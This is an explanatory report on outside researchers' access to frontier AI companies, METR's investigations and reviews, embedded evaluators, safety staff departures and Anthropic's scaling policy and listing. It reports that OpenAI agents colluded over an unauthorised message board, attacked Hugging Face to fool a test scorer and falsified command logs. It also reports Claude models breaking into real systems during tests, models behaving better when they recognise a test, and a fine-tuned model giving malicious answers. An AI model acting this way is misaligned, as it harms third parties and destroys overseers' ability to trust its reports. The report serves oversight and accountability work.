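Anyone can pay to use a company's public models. Companies have also sold fine-tuning for selected models, though usually not their strongest. Even this limited access can produce important findings. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

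Companies give model versions with weaker safeguards mainly to government institutes and a few trusted testers. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such access can be dangerous, and OpenAI has said it will review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

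OpenAI gave METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's full reasoning text. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

Outside researchers rarely get deeper access to the models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, began working with the internals of OpenAI's models only in November 2026. No outside research group has said publicly that it holds the weights of a leading closed model, although cloud companies store them to serve customers. Companies started to share some records of internal use in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies.

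### Why questioning a model is not enough

Auditors with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that audits limited to this access miss too much. A model may answer thousands of questions safely and fail on one that nobody thought to ask. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a question are most likely to cause a failure, look inside the model for the cause, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities.

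Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training methods, data, documents and the company's own test results. They conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because finding no problems means much less if they could only question the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that such access works on any kind of model, shows how the system will behave in practice, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since a minimum can still be too little for some purposes. But black-box tests are weaker evidence of behaviour in practice than they were in 2024, because models now often recognise tests and may behave better during them.

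The timing of a test also limits what it can find. Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught the problem.

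*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At Level 4, auditors check a company continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Auditors at the higher levels rely less on the company's word, so they need more access to its staff and records as well as its models. The outside investigations of 2026 look much closer to Level 1 than to Level 4, because they were short and the companies chose most of what the investigators saw.

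### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, looking into how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and some had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left on an unauthorised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

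The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through the board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also learned to falsify records of the commands they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Customers could not have discovered any of this, because the evidence was in internal logs and reasoning text, and one of the models was unreleased.

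OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training. It also excluded its own response to the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level account of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

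OpenAI was also unusually helpful. It had planned a two-day visit, but it twice invited the investigators back after they raised questions about the data, and it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

METR's staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledged that the worry affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, whatever the contract allows.

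### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had far less access for its October 2026 review of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal report in which the company argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

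The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other researchers can't check that judgement because the examples are still private.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication. It removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticized the company, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. A company with the right to veto criticism may therefore choose not to use it, but outsiders would probably never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

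METR also published a deeper investigation in November. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

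This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It had learned more than in October but could show readers less of its evidence. This limit on publishing is a serious drawback of deep access for a researcher who left a company partly to publish freely.

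Preparing material for outside researchers can be useful even before they read it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across a fourth case, in transcripts this search had missed, while they were assembling material for METR.

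Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The criticism is fair, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also thinks METR is too close to Anthropic socially to count as independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

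### Evaluators working inside OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work partly inside the company.

| Organisation | What it will study | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
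| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest account of its terms of access. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will see the full reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, along with internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves participants and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and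 Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo's agreement also protects its right to explain the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

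These terms let outside assessors see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

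Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but said the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, which seems right because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but a delay could also let a launch go ahead before the public hears of a problem.

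A researcher who has left OpenAI could in theory regain access through one of these groups. But OpenAI screens the groups' staff for conflicts of interest and confidentiality problems, so someone who left after a public dispute might not get in. The pilots also last only six weeks, which is enough to check a company's tests, but a research agenda like Superalignment's needed years of dependable access.

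### What departing staff may say and use

Unpublished methods, code and results remain confidential after a researcher leaves, and trade secret law protects many of them even without a contract. Employment contracts also usually give a company ownership of what its staff invent at work. California law exempts inventions that people make entirely in their own time, without the company's equipment or secrets, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business or research. That condition is likely to exclude an AI safety researcher's personal projects, so an employee who continues a rejected project in the evenings may need written permission to take it elsewhere.

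A researcher's right to join a competitor depends on where they work. California does not enforce most non-compete agreements, which makes quick moves such as Jan Leike's possible. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of these agreements nationally in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule before it took effect.

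Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or revealing that they had promised not to. OpenAI released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had also used some non-disparagement agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

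These changes freed people to give their opinions, but they still can't publish confidential evidence. The dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 was about this kind of information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not link the firings to METR and said it had found a pattern of violations of its information rules. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI signed the November agreement instead, but the firings may still make employees more cautious about what they tell the assessors.

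In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers of AI involve no illegal act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers part of this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, or using contracts to silence them, when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers reports to state or federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. The law doesn't give the same protection for reports to journalists, and it doesn't let anyone take confidential results to a new employer.

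The European Union's AI Act might eventually help outside researchers more directly. It allows the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to evaluate them. A company would find it much harder to withdraw that access than to end a voluntary pilot.

### How far open-weight models replace lost access

Anyone with enough chips can fine-tune an open-weight model, read its full reasoning, study its activations and change its weights. Researchers don't need a company to approve their results, and a company can't take back a copy they have already downloaded. This is more freedom than any of the outside evaluators had at OpenAI or Anthropic.

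The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which is a small handicap for research on methods. These open models are far stronger than the GPT-4 models that the Superalignment team used in 2023, so someone who left that team could now repeat its experiments on better models than OpenAI had at the time. Researchers can also use open-weight models to develop interpretability methods, tests for deception and training techniques.

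Such methods may still fail on a closed model, as Anthropic found when it tried one of its weak-to-strong methods on Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and their training may give these models different faults from those of Claude or GPT. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a method on several unrelated models, but only a closed model's developer can find out whether the method works on its newest model.

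A delay of some months matters more for research on dangers that first appear at the frontier. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders are further behind than a comparison of public models suggests. By the time an open-weight model can do something dangerous, a company's agents may have been doing it for half a year.

Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data private. A few projects, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, publish their data and intermediate versions, but these models are much weaker than the leading ones. No open-weight model can replace a company's internal records. Researchers could run a thousand open-weight agents to see whether they start to conspire, but METR needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

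## Whether the new organizations escape the old pressures

Researchers who leave a frontier company usually hope that the next organization will protect their work better. Anthropic is the best test of this hope. Its founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust the people in charge, and they have had almost six years to run a company their own way. In 2026, some of Anthropic's staff left over safety concerns.

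### The departures of 2026

Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in late August 2026. He and Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, were joining METR, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

Benton thinks every frontier company spends too little on safety because falling behind its competitors would hurt it so much. He wrote that this was "not about one particular company", and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He chose METR because he doubts that governments will restrain AI development as long as only company staff can see how fast it is moving. He wants companies to report serious incidents and near misses, and to let independent assessors check their safety plans against minimum standards.

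Engels studied the later stages of training and worked on "alignment stress testing", according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. After leaving DeepMind, he warned that AI could cause "immense harm" in the next five years, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). His warning is about where AI is heading and doesn't imply that DeepMind had stopped supporting his research.

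Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic rather than working on safety, resigned on September 8 and said he was leaving the industry. In posts that reached more than 100 million people, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

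Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. He left two months before he would have received any of his shares, so he had no financial reason to praise the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

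### Spending too little and dropping an agenda

Jan Leike said that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get the compute it needed for a particular programme of research. Benton and Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of this. They argued that the whole industry was moving too fast and doing too little about the risks.

Competition can cause this even if every company's leaders care about safety. Suppose a company could spend a month of computing time either on its next model or on a large safety experiment. If it runs the experiment and publishes the results, its rivals benefit without delaying their own models. Each company therefore has a reason to leave large experiments to the others, although they might all be safer if everyone ran more. The companies could agree to share the computing time needed or slow down together, but Benton points out that an agreement to hold back could expose them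 to lawsuits under competition law.

Anthropic could therefore support all its safety teams generously by the industry's standards and still spend far less than the problem requires. Some of its current employees seem to think so. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He said researchers had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

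The best reply is that safety also helps companies compete. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better, so safety and capability don't have to conflict. This gives companies a good reason to fund research that makes their current models more reliable, but a much weaker reason to fund work on dangers that customers haven't met yet, which was the work Leike had trouble getting compute for.

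A researcher whose agenda has lost support at one frontier company can join another that wants that work. But if the problem is competition between these companies, the new employer faces the same rivals, and the researcher has to look outside the industry, as Benton and Engels did.

### Signs that Anthropic's support has lasted

Anthropic still publishes research on the agendas former OpenAI staff brought with them. Chris Olah's team has studied circuits there since 2021. Anthropic researchers also published work on automated alignment research in April and August 2026, about two years after Leike arrived from OpenAI, where the Superalignment team lasted ten months.

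The size of Anthropic's safety teams is harder to judge. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, Marks and Olah lead other teams, and Benton led another until August. But outsiders don't know how many people or chips each team has, so a team could shrink considerably without their noticing.

Safety researchers at other companies still saw Anthropic as a good place to work. Andrea Vallone joined from OpenAI in January 2026. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can exploit AI models, had moved from Google DeepMind in 2025 and explained his reasons in detail.

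In *Career Update* (2025), Carlini wrote that DeepMind's leaders no longer supported the kind of security research he wanted to do. Getting papers approved had become harder, and he had published his recent work only by forcing it through "regardless of what the rules say". He believed research on the flaws of AI systems should be open by default, and papers should not read like press releases or legal documents.

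Carlini considered starting a security nonprofit, and several funders were interested. He also considered a university job. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before their release, and he thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people. The choice was also easy to reverse, because he could leave a company after two months without harming anyone else, while a nonprofit would need him for at least two or three years.

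He tested Anthropic's promises by spending more than twenty hours talking to people there, from the founders to junior researchers, and committed himself for only one year. He admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others could get the same assurances. His move shows that Anthropic was willing to accommodate a well-known researcher's agenda in 2025, but a less famous researcher might have had to accept whatever the company offered.

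Anthropic said in the summer of 2026 that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). This followed the discovery that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Press accounts differ on how much the company gave up. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some evaluations, while Nolan wrote that both had taken steps to pause training. Pausing training would be a much larger sacrifice because it delays the next model.

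The departures count against Anthropic to some extent. Benton's departure was not the first in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly quit both Anthropic and OpenAI in February. But a company can lose a researcher and continue the research. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he left, and nothing comparable has become public at Anthropic.

### A narrower promise to pause

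In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised that if a model's abilities outran the safeguards, the company would pause training or delay the release until the safeguards caught up.

Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. According to Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, the new version commits it to delaying development only if it is ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe is significant. If Anthropic thought a model was dangerous but believed a rival was level with it, the policy would not require a delay. The company also decides for itself whether it is ahead.

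Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Coxon described and rejected the same reasoning. The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company might achieve little. The new policy also introduced regular public risk reports, which outsiders such as METR can examine and criticise. But the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic gave it up when keeping it seemed to require a large sacrifice.

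The change could also affect research budgets. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard could delay a new model, so managers had a commercial reason to pay for the research needed to build that safeguard. A safety team asking for chips could point out that the launch depended on its work. The team can still make that argument under the new policy, but it is weaker.

This would mostly affect research on safeguards that the company needs soon, such as protection against jailbreaks or weight theft. The old policy gave much less help to research on supervising superhuman AI, which no launch depended on. Anthropic also published both of its 2026 studies of automated alignment research after the change, although the work may have begun earlier. There is no public evidence that a safety team has lost compute because of the new policy.

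### What the stock market listing could change

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company had set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors.

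Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's offering. Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The money Anthropic has raised could help safety research a great deal. If the company spent 1% of it on safety, that would be about $813 million, equal to most of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety and related work in all of 2026. No nonprofit can offer a researcher similar funding.

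But shareholders will expect a return. On the first day of trading, the investment bank Needham set a price target of $150 for the shares (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), about 55% above that day's closing price. To justify such a price, Anthropic has to keep growing quickly. It will also have to publish quarterly results, and after a bad quarter managers may try to save money on research that won't improve the next model, especially safety work on future systems.

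Anthropic has some protection against this. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Before the listing, it also gave the power to choose a majority of its directors over time to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. These arrangements make it easier for directors to defend an unprofitable safety programme, but don't require directors to fund one. They also don't protect the company from losing customers to a faster rival.

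Anthropic has been a public company for about two weeks, so nobody can yet tell which effect will be larger. A researcher who joined in 2021 or 2024 could not have known about the listing or the new scaling policy. Safe Superintelligence's staff may face a similar change if investors persuade the company to sell a product.

### John Schulman's six months at Anthropic

A researcher may also leave the new organization long before it changes. John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment research in May 2024, moved to Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He left Anthropic about six months later and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's startup.

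Schulman praised Anthropic's research environment when he left and said he had found another opportunity compelling, so his departure isn't evidence that Anthropic neglected his work. By his own account, his earlier departure from OpenAI wasn't a sign of neglect either. He may have left Anthropic simply because he wanted to help build a new company.

Still, his moves should warn outsiders against reading too much into a hiring announcement. In August 2024 Anthropic seemed to have gained another senior alignment researcher for years, but he left after six months, which is barely long enough to set up a team and finish a first project. An agenda that relied on Schulman would have lost its leader twice in nine months, even though neither company had cut its budget. Leike's agenda has been more stable at Anthropic partly because he stayed and partly because colleagues such as Jan Hendrik Kirchner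 know the work well enough to continue it.

### Nonprofits and their funders

A nonprofit has no shareholders and no model to launch, but it still needs funding. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the grants that AI safety organisations expect in 2026, so a researcher it turns down has few other sources of large grants. If its staff lose interest in an approach, several organisations could lose funding at about the same time. A researcher who left a company because one manager disliked the work may depend just as much on one grantmaker's opinion.

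The best reply is that a grantmaker has different motives from a manager. Coefficient Giving doesn't need chips for a product, so it has no commercial reason to prefer research that helps with the next launch. When Rishub Jain sought funding for an idea that his colleagues at DeepMind had given up on, Coefficient Giving encouraged him to ask for more than he had planned. It can make mistakes too, but they are likely to differ from a company's, so some neglected ideas get a second chance.

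Short grants cause a different problem. The founders of Jain's nonprofit have 18 months of support. They will need to start looking for more money well before it runs out, and they will want results to show. This favours experiments that finish quickly over theoretical work like Paul Christiano's, which may produce nothing impressive for years.

A grant's end date forces an organisation to explain why its idea still deserves money, which is useful because some ideas no longer do. A short grant can also be more dependable than a long promise. OpenAI pledged compute to its Superalignment team over four years but disbanded the team in less than one. A nonprofit with 18 months of money in the bank can at least plan for that long.

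### Money and access from the companies

Some of the nonprofits' money comes indirectly from the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has provided most of Coefficient Giving's funds and was an early investor in Anthropic. He has pledged to give away most of his wealth, so a rise in Anthropic's share price may mainly allow him to donate more. But safety organisations' budgets then depend partly on the success of a company that some of them criticise.

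Anthropic's listing will probably strengthen this connection. According to Dina, its staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and some are likely to donate to AI safety. More donors would make nonprofits less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but the nonprofits' income would still fall if AI companies lost value. That might happen if governments slowed AI development, as many of these nonprofits would like. Donors can reduce the problem by selling their shares early and giving cash, since nonprofits would keep that money even if the share price later fell.

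Evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest because they need access to the companies' models. METR, for example, accepted free credits from OpenAI, and its staff worried that they might lose future invitations if they wrote a harsh report. A safety team inside a company worries about upsetting managers for much the same reason.

METR's record is the strongest evidence that the new organizations can resist the old pressures. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic still let METR study its research that autumn. Evaluators also have a reason not to be too lenient, since their reports are useful to a company only while other people trust them. But this independence depends on how much companies want METR's approval, because METR has no legal power to make them cooperate if they stop caring what outsiders think. Government institutes may eventually have such powers,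 but they answer to politicians, who changed the mandates of both the British and American institutes in 2025.

### Keeping staff

Frontier companies can pay much more than most nonprofits, especially when shares are included. They also offer things a nonprofit can't buy. For example, someone studying how quickly AI is speeding up AI research may decide that only a company has the data to answer the question. Small organisations suffer most when researchers leave for these companies, because losing two or three people can end a project.

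If working for an evaluator is a good way to get a job at a frontier company, the evaluator's staff also have a reason not to offend a possible employer. Government has the same problem, because regulators sometimes go on to work for the firms they supervised. An evaluator could ask staff to report job talks with a company they are assessing and take them off that assessment, or make them wait before joining the company. A long wait might put off the experienced researchers the evaluator most wants to hire.

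Nonprofits benefit when researchers leave companies to join them. Benton knows from experience how a safety team at Anthropic works and what its staff worry about in private, which should make him a better investigator. Shares can also make leaving easier, because an employee who has sold some can afford to take a lower salary. Many more of Anthropic's staff will be in that position after the listing. Nonprofits can narrow the pay gap a little by raising salaries, but this uses up grants faster and leaves less money for compute.
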